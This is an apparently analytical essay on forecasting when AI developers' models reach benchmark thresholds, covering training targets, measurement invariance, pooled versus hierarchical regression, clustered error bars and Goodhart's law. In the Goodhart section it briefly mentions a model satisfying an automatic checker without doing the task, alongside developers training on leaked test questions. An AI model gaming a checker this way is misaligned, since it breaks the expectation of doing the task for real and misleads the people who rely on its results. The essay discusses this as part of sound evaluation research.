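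Epoch AI dates the current wave of this training to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since widened the range of tasks. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all the improvement in its main models came from later training. If so, pretraining compute would explain almost none of the differences between those models.

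The tasks come in environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, tools and a way to check the result. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. To make a coding task, an AI agent checks that it can run and automatically test a software project, picks a point in the project's history and designs a change to make from there. It then specifies which tests should go from failing to passing and which should keep passing.

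DeepSeek also collects model failures that its employees encounter, rebuilds them as environments and uses them for "targeted reinforcement learning against observed model weaknesses". This describes a training target directly, though the target changes as the model improves. The target also depends on what employees use the model for. Staff at an AI company presumably submit more failures in programming than in, say, nursing.

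Code is a common target because a computer can check it easily. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found that many methods for turning existing tasks into environments focus on coding. One of them, Scale-SWE, uses three AI agents to build the environment, write the tests and write the problem statement. In another, CLI-Gym, agents break a working system to create repair tasks. When developers can all generate such tasks in bulk, their models may end up with similar coding skills and differ more in areas where tasks are hard to make or check.

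Spending is another sign that a developer is training toward a target. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. This figure is for planned, not actual, spending, but it shows how much a developer might pay for specialised training.

Some developers also release separate models for a single purpose. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math for mathematics and, in July 2025, Qwen3-Coder for programming. Forecasters can account for these targets most easily because the models' names reveal them. A general-purpose model can have just as much specialised training that its name doesn't show.

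### How far the gains transfer

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a direct test of transfer. DeepSeek took a version of the model from before reinforcement learning and trained it only on artificial agentic tasks. The model improved substantially on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on: Tau2Bench, which simulates customer service, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test the use of outside software. Familiarity with one benchmark's layout can't easily explain gains on all three. But all three involve using tools over many steps, as the training tasks did, so the experiment is evidence of transfer within one broad ability. It doesn't show whether mathematics or biology would also improve.

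In the same report, DeepSeek gave 50 of its artificial tasks to other developers' models, which had presumably never trained on them. GPT-5 solved 62% on the first attempt, Gemini 3 Pro 51%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 34% and DeepSeek's own experimental model 12%. Claude's ranking here does not reflect the strength in agentic work that earlier Claude models had shown ("Claudiness"). With 50 tasks, the margin of error on each score is up to about 14 points, so the gap between GPT-5 and Claude is probably real, but the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini may be due to chance.

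Practice with a question format also improves scores on other benchmarks, but apparently only when their format is similar. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks closed the gaps on ARC, HellaSwag and GPQA. It worked less well on MMLU-Pro until they reduced the number of answer options. A forecaster who wants to know whether a developer's lead is real should therefore check whether it persists on a test of the same ability in an unfamiliar format.

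### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to people from different cultures. They call a test measurement invariant if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper against testing AI models with questionnaires designed for humans, uses a formal definition from 1993. With developers as the groups, it becomes

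F(X | ability = t, developer = l) = F(X | ability = t),

where F is the distribution of the score X. Once the ability is known, the developer's name should add no information about the score.

A benchmark can fail this condition with a multiple-choice question such as "Which planet has the shortest year?", with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. Suppose two developers' models can each answer 60% of questions of this difficulty and guess the rest. The first developer trained its models on lettered options, so they always give the letter that matches their answer. They score 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 70%. The second developer's models fail to match their answer to its letter half the time and give a random letter instead. They score half of 70% plus half of 25%, or 47.5%. In the fill-in form, both would score 70%.

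In logits, the gap is 0.95, nearly as large as the hypothetical difference in intercepts that moved a forecast by eight months. The gap also grows with ability. If both developers' models come to know 90% of the answers, they score 92.5% and 59%, a gap of about 2.2 logits. The second developer's line would therefore have a lower intercept and a shallower slope, even though its models know just as much. *Position* also describes a weaker condition, metric invariance, which requires equal slopes but allows different intercepts, and this benchmark fails that condition too.

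In a regression of benchmark scores on general capability, a developer's intercept may be high because its models are better at the particular ability being tested, or because the benchmark gives them more credit for the same ability. Scores on that one benchmark aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### Construct validity in 2026

Invariance is one part of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a test can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of the ability or because something irrelevant influences its scores, as the lettered options did above.

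General capability scores may have a similar problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed 19 reasoning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 72% of their shared variance. The factor rose with the number of parameters, so the thesis treats it as partly a stand-in for model size. Its alternative statistical model, which uses logits and explicitly includes size, splits most of the shared variance between two factors (41% and 36%). But a version that used logits without size gave almost the same split, so switching to logits seems to explain more of the difference than including size does. The alternative model also had a lower average squared error than principal components when predicting results on unseen tasks (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

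In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested invariance between developers on HarmBench, which measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests. They grouped 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared the two developers' pass rates within each band. On 13 of 398 items, the pass rates differed by more than chance would explain.

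HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues estimated ability separately for each type, only one item still differed between developers. The other differences probably arose because the developers' models have different strengths across the three types, which a single score doesn't show. For example, whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised the text. However, the separate estimates were based on the same items being tested, so they may have masked real differences between the developers. The groups were also small, and models from one developer aren't independent of each other.

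A much larger study, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), found that such differences rarely change the overall ranking but often decide close comparisons. It used answers from thousands of open models on five benchmarks and grouped the models by name into families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Zheng and Yang looked for questions on which equally able models from different families performed differently, then rescored the models on the half of the questions with the smallest differences. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was at least 0.90. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs from different families that were originally within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with typically 11% to 25% for random subsets of the same length. No family gained consistently across benchmarks,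 so a forecaster couldn't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed bonus for Qwen or Llama.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives further evidence that broad comparisons are fairly safe. It estimated the difficulty of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions from 122 models' answers, and the estimates stayed relatively stable when it left out one developer's models at a time. But all of these invariance tests used short questions or requests, not the long agentic tasks for which developers now build training environments.

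## How does one developer's target bias a pooled regression?

A training target raises a developer's benchmark scores whether its models have gained a real ability or only familiarity with the test. A pooled regression fits one line to all developers' scores, and the forecaster uses that line for each of them. The line can therefore be too shallow for the developer with the target and too steep for the others.

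### Two developers and one line

In a hypothetical case, two developers, A and B, have each released three models. Only B trains for the ability being forecast.

| Developer | ECI (x) | Logit (y) | Score | Residual from the pooled line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | −2.0 | 12% | +0.24 |
| A | 145 | −1.5 | 18% | −0.38 |
| A | 150 | −1.0 | 27% | −0.99 |
| B | 142 | −1.8 | 14% | −0.01 |
| B | 147 | −0.3 | 43% | +0.38 |
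| B | 152 | 1.2 | 77% | +0.76 |

A's models gain 0.1 logits per ECI point and B's gain 0.3. B's weakest model lies exactly on A's line, as it would if B had begun training for the ability only after releasing that model. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, minimizes the sum of squared residuals. The least-squares line for all six models has a slope of 0.223 and passes through their average, at an ECI of 146 and a logit of −0.9.

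Suppose the threshold of interest is a logit of 2, which is a score of 88%, and that each developer's ECI rises by 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. The forecasts are then:

| Developer | Line used | ECI needed | Months after its latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Pooled | 159.0 | 6.0 |
| B | B's own | 154.7 | 2.3 |
| A | Pooled | 159.0 | 7.7 |
| A | A's own | 180.0 | 26 |

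The pooled forecast is almost four months too late for B and a year and a half too early for A. Because B reaches the threshold first, the pooled forecast is also almost four months too late as a prediction of when any developer will first reach it.

The usual check on the fit would not reveal this, because the correlation between x and y is high, at 0.86. The forecaster can see it by sorting the residuals by developer. B's residuals rise with ECI while A's fall, so the two sets diverge and would keep diverging beyond the data. Real scores are noisier, so three models per developer might not be enough to tell this pattern from chance.

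### Where the pooled slope comes from

The pooled slope mixes two comparisons. One is between models from the same developer, and the other is between the developers' averages. To separate them, write x̄ for the mean ECI of all models and x̄_l for the mean of developer l's models. Each model's distance from the overall mean then splits into two parts:

x − x̄ = (x − x̄_l) + (x̄_l − x̄).

Squaring both sides and adding up over all models gives the total sum of squares. The cross term disappears, because each developer's deviations from its own mean add up to zero. This leaves

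S_total = S_within + S_between,

where S_within is the sum of (x − x̄_l)² and S_between is the sum of (x̄_l − x̄)². The products of x and y deviations split in the same way. Since the least-squares slope is the sum of those products divided by S_total, it follows that

b_pooled = (S_within × b_within + S_between × b_between) / (S_within + S_between).

Here b_within is the slope after subtracting each developer's averages from its own data, and b_between is the slope of a line through those averages, counting each developer once per model. Heckman (2023) derives the same result for any grouped data in *Panel Data Analysis*. His formula also includes a factor that can reduce the weight of the between-group part. This factor is 1 in a pooled regression and smaller in a hierarchical model, which is one way that partial pooling works.

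In the example, each developer's three models contribute 50 to S_within, for a total of 100, and b_within is 0.2. The averages are (145, −1.5) for A and (147, −0.3) for B, so b_between is 1.2/2, or 0.6, and S_between is 6. The pooled slope is therefore

(100 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.6) / 106 = 23.6 / 106 = 0.223.

The between-developer slope of 0.6 is twice as steep as B's own and six times as steep as A's because the developer with the target also happens to have slightly more capable models. It does not describe how any developer's models improve. Statisticians have long warned about mixing between-developer and within-developer slopes. Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, quote a standard textbook that calls the result "an uninterpretable blend", and Sanders and Konold, in *X Matters Too*, call it the "blended slope" problem.

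The between-developer part has little weight in the example, but it can have much more in practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba released 33 of the models in Epoch AI's data between January and early August 2026. About 37% of the variation in those models' ECI is between developers, compared with 6% in the example. So more than a third of the weight in a pooled slope would come from comparing developers' averages, which partly reflect the sizes of model each developer chose to release.

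The within-developer slope is also a weighted average. Each developer's slope is weighted by that developer's share of S_within, which is large for a developer with many models spread over a wide range of capability. OpenAI's 11 models range from an ECI of 144 to 162 and would get 49% of the weight, while Anthropic's seven range from 152 to 162 and would get 11%. If only Anthropic had a steeper slope on some ability, the pooled slope would barely change.

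### Omitted variables and reversed slopes

When developers share a slope but have different intercepts, the bias is a case of omitted-variable bias. A regression suffers from this when it leaves out something that affects y and is correlated with x, because the fitted slope then absorbs part of the missing variable's effect. Here the missing variable is the developer. If the true relationship is y = a_l + b·x + e, the pooled slope is on average

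b + Σ(a_l − ā)(x − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where ā is the mean intercept over all models. The second term is the bias. It is positive if developers with high intercepts also tend to have high ECIs, negative if they tend to have low ones, and zero if the two are unrelated.

The bias can reverse the sign of the slope. Suppose one developer specialises in coding and has three models with ECIs of 130, 135 and 140 and logits of 0, 0.5 and 1 on a coding test. Another developer makes general models and has three with ECIs of 150, 155 and 160 and logits of −1, −0.5 and 0. Each developer's models gain 0.1 logits per ECI point, but the pooled slope is −0.029. A forecaster who ignored which developer made each model would conclude that models get slightly worse at coding as they become more capable. *Introduction to Panel Data*, course notes from William & Mary, illustrates the same error with three groups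 whose individual lines all slope in the opposite direction to the pooled line.

This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that it is more common than people think and most likely when someone uses data about one level, such as populations, to draw conclusions about another, such as individuals. Hamaker and Grasman give the example of typing. A person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual, but people who usually type fast make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice. Accounting for a third variable can also strengthen or weaken an association without reversing it, as Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) point out in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*. In AI forecasting, a slope that is somewhat too steep or too shallow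 is more likely than one with the wrong sign, and harder to notice.

A simple check is to add each developer's mean ECI to the regression as a second variable. *Within- and between-group regression for improving the robustness of causal claims* explains that this variable's coefficient estimates the difference between b_between and b_within, so a value far from zero is a warning against pooling. The check is weak with few developers. In the example the coefficient is 0.4, but a line through two averages always fits perfectly, so we can't tell from the data whether 0.4 is more than chance.

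Giving each developer its own intercept removes the omitted-variable bias but hardly helps in the example. The common slope falls from 0.223 to 0.2, and B's line then reaches the threshold at 158.5, or 5.6 months after its latest model, whereas B's own slope gives 2.3 months. Most of the error comes from forcing B to share a slope with A. *Conclusions beyond support* (Schielzeth and Forstmeier, 2009) showed that regressions in which only the intercept varies by group give overconfident estimates when the groups also differ in slope.

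### Jumps, steeper slopes and temporary leads

A target need not change a developer's slope. Extra training might produce a one-off jump, after which the developer's models improve at the old rate from a higher level. It might also produce a lead that later disappears. Researchers who study the effect of a new policy on data over time use a regression that separates a jump from a change in slope, described in *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis*. With ECI in place of time, it becomes

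y = a + b·x + c·D + d·D·(x − x₀).

D is 0 for models from before the developer adopted the target and 1 for later ones, and x₀ is the ECI its models had reached at adoption. The coefficient c is the jump at that point, and d is the change in slope. Estimating d requires at least two models from before adoption and two from after, and *The performance of interrupted time series designs* notes the same requirement for its own data.

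With only one model after the change, the forecaster has to guess. Suppose that A's line from the example described every developer until one of them released a model with an ECI of 155 and a logit of 0.5, where the line predicts −0.5. The extra logit is compatible with very different dates for reaching 88%:

| What the extra logit is | ECI needed | Months after the release |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a steeper slope, 0.3 from an ECI of 150 | 160 | 4 |
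| A one-off jump | 170 | 13 |
| A temporary lead that is gone before the threshold | 180 | 21 |

A pooled regression gives the same forecast in all three cases because the data are the same. If this developer and one rival each have models at 140, 145, 150 and 155, and the rival's models are all on the old line, the pooled slope is 0.13 and the forecast is about 14 months. This is nearly right for a jump, ten months too late for a steeper slope, and seven months too early for a temporary lead.

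The developer's next model will usually provide more evidence than any refinement of the regression could. At an ECI of 160, its logit should be about 2 if the slope has changed, 1 if there was only a jump, and less than 1 if the lead is already shrinking. But a developer on the steeper slope will have reached the threshold by then.

The table assumes that a temporary lead ends because the developer's own models fall back to the old line, for instance after the developer moves on to other targets. A lead also ends when competitors adopt the same target and catch up, much as Anthropic's models made up their shortfall in mathematics within about half a year. In that case the developer keeps its gain, and a line fitted mostly to the competitors' earlier models would predict dates for the competitors that are too late.

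Once every developer has made the same jump, the pooled regression has the opposite problem. If there are models at every fifth point from 140 to 165, with a true slope of 0.1 and a jump of 1 logit between 150 and 155, a straight line fitted to them has a slope of 0.15, because it spreads the jump over the whole range. The forecast then extends a one-time gain into the future, and at 20 points beyond the last model it is about 1.2 logits too high. Familiarity with a test's format would have this effect, and so might some of the recent gains in hacking and virology.

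### Why the error bars are too narrow

Forecasters usually publish a range of dates as well as a central estimate. The standard formulas for such ranges assume that each model's residual is independent. But models from one developer share data, training methods, test settings and sometimes a base model, so if one of them scores above the regression line, the next probably will too.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. If each of several developers has n models, and the correlation between residuals from the same developer is ρ, then

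design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ.

If five developers each have six releases, and releases from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5, or 3.5. The 30 releases then carry as much information about average performance as about 9 independent ones (30/3.5). The true standard error is the square root of 3.5, or nearly 1.9, times what the usual formula gives.

Further releases from the same developers add almost no information. If the five developers had released a hundred models each, the 500 releases would carry as much information as just under ten independent ones. Thirty releases from ten developers would carry as much as 15. A correlation below 0.5 can still matter if the groups are large. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) describes a study of the earnings of 18,946 Americans in which the correlation within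 states was only 0.032. For a variable that was the same for everyone in a state, the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the default ones.

The loss is smaller for the slope. Cameron and Miller give the approximate inflation of its variance as

1 + ρ_x × ρ × (n − 1),

where ρ_x is the correlation between x values from the same developer. If every developer had only models of one capability level, ρ_x would be 1 and the full 3.5 would apply. For the 33 models from 2026 discussed above, ρ_x is about 0.36, which would make the factor 1.9 and the 30 releases worth about 16 independent ones. A forecast depends on both the level and the slope of the line, so its error bars need widening for both. The constant ρ is a simplification too. Successive models probably have more in common than models released two years apart, and a correlation that fades with time costs less information.

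Standard software can calculate cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for any pattern of correlation within a group. But the method estimates how much groups vary by comparing them, so it needs many groups, and there are few leading AI developers. In simulations that Cameron and Miller report, a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time did so 6.8% of the time with 30 groups, 11.8% with ten and 20.8% with five. A correction for small numbers of groups reduced the last figure only to 13.8%. The problem is worse when groups differ in size, and developers differ greatly in how many models they release.

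Estimating the effect of a target that only one developer has is harder still. MacKinnon and Webb (2017) warn in *Pitfalls when Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* that cluster-robust standard errors can be much too small when only a few groups received the treatment, even if there are many groups overall. Here the treatment is the target, and only one developer received it.

Widening the error bars also does not change the fitted line. In the two-developer example, a corrected standard error would make the forecast for B less certain, but the central estimate would still be an ECI of 159.0.

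### Goodhart's law

All the errors so far are in predicting when a model will reach a certain benchmark score. Forecasters usually use the score as a proxy for an ability outside the test, such as breaking into real computer systems. A developer that trains for the benchmark can weaken the link between the score and the ability, so an accurate forecast of the score may lead to a badly wrong forecast of the ability.

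This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his point that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

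David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. All four can affect benchmarks.

- **Regressional:** the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for whatever else affects it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Likewise, the model with the best score on a benchmark has probably had some luck or some practice with the format.
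- **Extremal:** the correlation holds over the usual range and breaks down beyond it. A hacking test may rank today's models correctly and still be a poor guide to what a score of 95% means, which is the range a forecaster is extrapolating into.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal rise together without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Training a model to write longer answers then produces length without quality.
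- **Adversarial:** someone manipulates the proxy. A developer might train on leaked test questions, or a model might find a way to satisfy an automatic checker without doing the task.

How badly a proxy fails depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If G and ξ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a model that scores 2 units above average is on average 1 unit above in ability. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still indicates a more able model. The outcome changes if ξ has a heavier tail than G, meaning that most discrepancies are small and a few are enormous. The highest scores then come mainly from models with enormous discrepancies, and under the conditions the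 paper sets out, M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores.

This is a mathematical result about random quantities, and whether benchmark scores have such tails is an empirical question. But heavy training for one test by one or two developers would tend to produce a few very large discrepancies. Forecasts are also unusually sensitive to these discrepancies because a frontier trend uses only the top scorers.

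Giving each developer its own line does not solve this problem, and can make it worse. Suppose B's models in the example had really improved at the same rate as A's, 0.1 logits per point, and the rest of their gain was specific to the benchmark. B's true ability would then reach the threshold at an ECI of 180, two years after its latest model. The pooled line predicts six months, and B's own line, which fits B's scores perfectly, predicts a little over two months.

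## How does a hierarchical model let developers differ?

Most developers have too few models for a forecaster to fit a reliable line to each developer separately. A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate lines and the pooled regression. Each developer has its own line, which the forecaster estimates partly from that developer's scores and partly from everyone else's.

### Complete, no and partial pooling

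Statisticians call fitting a single line to all groups complete pooling, and fitting a separate line to each group no pooling. Gelman and Hill's *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models* treats the two as extremes of one general model. Its chapter *Multilevel linear models* illustrates the problem with both, using measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties. Complete pooling gives every county the same average, so it can't show which counties have the most radon, which is what the study was meant to find. No pooling gives each county the average of its own houses. Lac Qui Parle County then has the highest average, based on only two houses. Small samples often produce extreme averages by chance, so no pooling makes the counties look more different than they are.

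Partial pooling falls between the two. For AI developers, the model is

y = a_l + b_l·x + e,

(a_l, b_l) ~ Normal((α, β), Σ).

The first line gives each developer l its own intercept and slope, as before. The second treats these as draws from a normal distribution shared by all developers, with average intercept α and average slope β. The matrix Σ contains the spread of the intercepts, the spread of the slopes and the correlation between them. The model reduces to the pooled regression if both spreads are zero, and to a separate regression for each developer if they are infinite. *AI Cartography* (2026) includes intercepts and slopes of this kind in a statistical model of benchmark scores, with AI models grouped by contributor.

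It helps to measure x from a typical ECI, such as 145, so that the intercept is a developer's level at that point rather than the score of an imaginary model with an ECI of zero. The correlation between levels and slopes can also matter, because if developers with high levels tend to have steep slopes, a developer's level is evidence about its slope.

Partial pooling can include developers with very little data. According to *Multilevel linear models*, two observations per group are enough, and many of the groups can have just one. Alibaba, which has a single model in the Cybench data, could therefore have its own line. The line's level would come partly from that model's score, and its slope almost entirely from the other developers' data.

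### The weight on a developer's own data

There are two sources of information about developer B's slope. One is the estimate from B's own models, which has a standard error s. The other is the shared distribution, which has mean β and spread τ. The best combination weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its spread. The weight on B's own estimate is therefore

w = (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²) = τ² / (τ² + s²),

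and the partially pooled slope is

w × (B's own slope) + (1 − w) × β.

B's own data count for more when developers differ a lot (large τ) or when B has many informative models (small s). The two sources count equally when s and τ are the same.

In the radon data, on a logarithmic scale, measurements within a county had a spread of 0.76 and the counties' levels had a spread of 0.33. An average over n houses has a standard error of 0.76/√n, which falls to 0.33 at about five houses. Knowing only that a county is in Minnesota is about as informative as five measurements from it. In estimating each county's level, the average of Lac Qui Parle's two houses gets a weight of 27%, while the average of Hennepin County's 105 houses gets 95%.

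### The two-developer example

In the example from the previous section, B trained for the ability and A did not. B's slope was 0.3 logits per ECI point, and its latest model had an ECI of 152 and a logit of 1.2, below the threshold of 2. Two developers are too few to estimate β and τ, so suppose data on other developers give a mean slope of 0.2.

The value of s also has to come from outside the example, because B's three scores lie exactly on a line, unlike real scores. If scores typically scattered by 0.7 logits around a developer's line, s would be 0.7/√50, or about 0.1, where 50 is the sum of squares for B's ECI values. With τ = 0.05, w is 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.2, and B's slope is 0.22. With τ = 0.1, w is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25.

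The forecast also depends on where the line starts. It can start from B's latest model or pass through the average of B's three models, as an ordinary fitted intercept would make it do. The table gives the number of months after B's latest model at which B reaches the threshold:

| Estimate of B's slope | Slope | Line starts from latest model | Line passes through B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mean only (τ = 0) | 0.20 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
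| Partial pooling, τ = 0.05 | 0.22 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Partial pooling, τ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| B's own data only | 0.30 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The pooled regression gave 6.0 months, mostly because its line passes 0.76 logits below B's latest score. Keeping the pooled slope of 0.223 but starting from that score gives 3.1 months, which removes nearly four fifths of the error. A developer intercept can therefore correct most of the error here if it reflects B's current level. An intercept that weights all three models equally helps much less, because the shared slope is too shallow to get from B's average to its latest score.

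Starting from the latest model makes the forecast sensitive to noise in that model's score. If the model scored 0.7 logits too high, the forecast would be 2.7 months too early at a slope of 0.22. The better starting point depends on whether the scatter comes from luck on the test, which won't carry over to B's next model, or from real improvement, which probably will.

### When the unusual developer matters most

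When data are scarce, partial pooling moves an unusual developer's estimated level, as well as its slope, towards the average. Consider a new developer whose only model scores 1.5 logits above the common line. If developers' levels have a spread of 0.5 and scores scatter by 0.7, then w is 0.34, and the hierarchical model estimates the developer's lead at only 0.5 logits. If the whole lead is real, the forecast is a logit too low, which at a slope of 0.2 makes it more than four months too late. In a safety forecast, accuracy matters most for a developer like this, because it may be the first to reach a dangerous capability.

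More data would correct the error, but perhaps too late. If B released a fourth model 5 ECI points above its third, s would fall to 0.063 and the weight on B's own slope would rise from 0.2 to 0.38 (with τ = 0.05), but the fourth model would already be past the threshold.

The standard illustration comes from baseball. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. They moved each player's early average about 79% of the way towards the group average. This cut the total squared error to less than a third of what the unadjusted averages gave and improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players.

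One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. Clemente began with an average of .400, the method predicted .290, and he finished with .346. His early average was too high by almost as much as the prediction was too low. The best prediction for him would have given his own data much more weight than the method used for the whole group.

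Partial pooling doesn't always underestimate leaders. The developer with the steepest estimated slope has probably had some luck, so a forecaster who took its slope at face value would tend to predict dates that are too early. If slopes follow the assumed normal distribution, the partially pooled estimates are right on average, even for the developers that look most extreme. The estimates can be biased when a developer differs from the others for a reason the distribution leaves out, such as a training target.

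### Heavy-tailed distributions

Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, point out that increasing τ doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the adjustment by the same proportion for every player, including the ordinary ones. They recommend changing the shape of the distribution instead. A Cauchy distribution is roughly like a normal one in the middle but has much heavier tails, which make extreme values rare but believable. Replacing the normal distribution with a Cauchy raised the prediction for Clemente from .290 to .314 and reduced the total squared error for all 18 players by 5%.

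The Cauchy distribution did not improve every prediction. Thurman Munson began the season at .178 and then hit .316. The Cauchy prediction stayed closer to his bad start than the normal one did, so it was slightly worse (.238 against .245). Likewise, a forecaster using a heavy-tailed distribution will sometimes mistake a developer's lucky score for a lasting strength. Predictions also depend on how the model estimates the distribution's centre and spread. The version with the lowest total error, which also used a Cauchy distribution but estimated these differently, predicted only .291 for Clemente.

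Heavy tails make much difference only when a developer is clearly unusual. In the example, B's estimated slope is one standard error above the mean. With τ = 0.1, a normal distribution adjusts the slope to 0.25, and a Cauchy distribution with the same quartiles adjusts it to 0.24, pulling it slightly more towards the average. If B's estimated slope were 0.6, four standard errors above the mean, the normal distribution would give 0.40 and the Cauchy 0.54. A heavy-tailed model therefore keeps an extreme developer's estimate from being pulled too far towards the average when the data are reasonably good, but it doesn't help with a moderately unusual developer that has three noisy scores.

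The heavy-tailed version may not score better on routine checks even when it predicts better. Pericchi and Perez compared their models on two common measures of predictive accuracy, and the normal distribution did slightly better on both. Yet only the Cauchy models' 80% prediction intervals included Clemente's final average. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review proofs that heavy-tailed models can discard conflicting information, but warn that the proofs don't extend to models as complex as those in routine use.

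An older remedy, from Efron and Morris, caps how far the method can move any player from his own average. One version of the cap gave .351 for Clemente, very close to the truth, but it made the total error somewhat larger than with no cap, and the largest single error, for Munson, grew by 38%. A looser cap gave .334 for Clemente and a smaller total error than no cap.

### Exchangeability and known targets

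The shared distribution relies on exchangeability, the assumption that before seeing the data, a forecaster has no information that distinguishes one developer's parameters from another's. Swapping the developers' names would therefore not change the forecaster's predictions.

Exchangeable groups can still differ from one another. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) describes a 1972 objection by the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who doubted that schools could be exchangeable when records showed that they differed widely. The article replies that the model allows for such differences, and that a forecaster who has information about a particular school should add that information to the model.

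Whether groups are exchangeable depends on whether the forecaster can tell in advance which ones will be different. *BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6*, a solution to a textbook exercise, concerns the divorce rates of eight American states, including Utah and Nevada, without saying which rate belongs to which state. The rates are exchangeable even though one or two of them are likely to be unusual. They would no longer be exchangeable if each were labeled with its state, because anyone who knows about Nevada's divorce laws would expect its rate to be high.

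A forecaster who knows that one of six developers is secretly training for virology, but not which, is in the first position, so the appropriate distribution is a mixture. Suppose five slopes in six are near 0.2 and one in six is near 0.4, each group with a spread of 0.05. If a developer's estimated slope is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1, there is about an even chance that it is the one with the target. Its slope is about 0.4 if it has the target and about 0.24 if it doesn't. The average of the two, 0.32, would be a poor estimate in either case, so the forecaster should report two possible dates.

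Once the forecaster learns that the developer is B, exchangeability fails. One of the comments under the 2022 article explains what it means to ignore such information. Leaving a known difference out of the model is the same as including it and assuming that its coefficient is exactly zero. To include it, the forecaster makes the average slope depend on the target:

b_l ~ Normal(β + γ·u_l, τ²).

Here u_l is 1 if developer l has the target and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the expected difference in slope. B's estimate now moves towards the average for developers with the target. If earlier cases suggested an average of 0.28, B's slope would be 0.284 even with w = 0.2, and starting from its latest model, B would reach the threshold in 2.4 months.

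Good information about groups can be as useful as a lot of data. In the radon study, adding each county's soil uranium to the model reduced the unexplained spread between counties from 0.33 to 0.16. The model's prediction for a county before anyone measured its houses was then as informative as about 23 measurements, up from five.

Training targets are harder to measure than uranium because developers reveal only some of them. A forecaster might also infer a target from a developer's high scores, which uses the same evidence twice. If B is the only developer with the target, its scores are the only data on γ. The adjustment then stops the other developers from pulling B's slope down, but it adds no information about B, so B's line is no better than one fitted to its models alone.

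### Developers that change

The hierarchical model so far gives each developer one line for all its AI models, so their release order affects the estimate only through ECI. Another commenter on the 2022 article objects to this feature of exchangeability. A forecaster who assumes exchangeability must make the same prediction from a series of successes and failures whether they were mixed together or the failures all came first. In the second case, most people would suspect that something had changed.

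One remedy is to let a developer's level drift from one release to the next:

a_l,t = a_l,t−1 + d,

where t counts the developer's releases and d is a random change with a mean of zero. This settles the earlier question about where B's line should start. If drift is typically as large as the scatter in a single score, the estimated level eventually moves 62% of the way towards each new score. If drift is a tenth as large, it moves about 10% of the way, and the estimate stays close to a long-run average. The slope can drift in the same way.

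Allowing for drift makes forecasts more uncertain. After four more releases, the accumulated drift is typically twice as large as after one. The forecaster also has to estimate the size of the drift, and with only a short series of releases it is hard to tell whether an unusual score was drift or noise.

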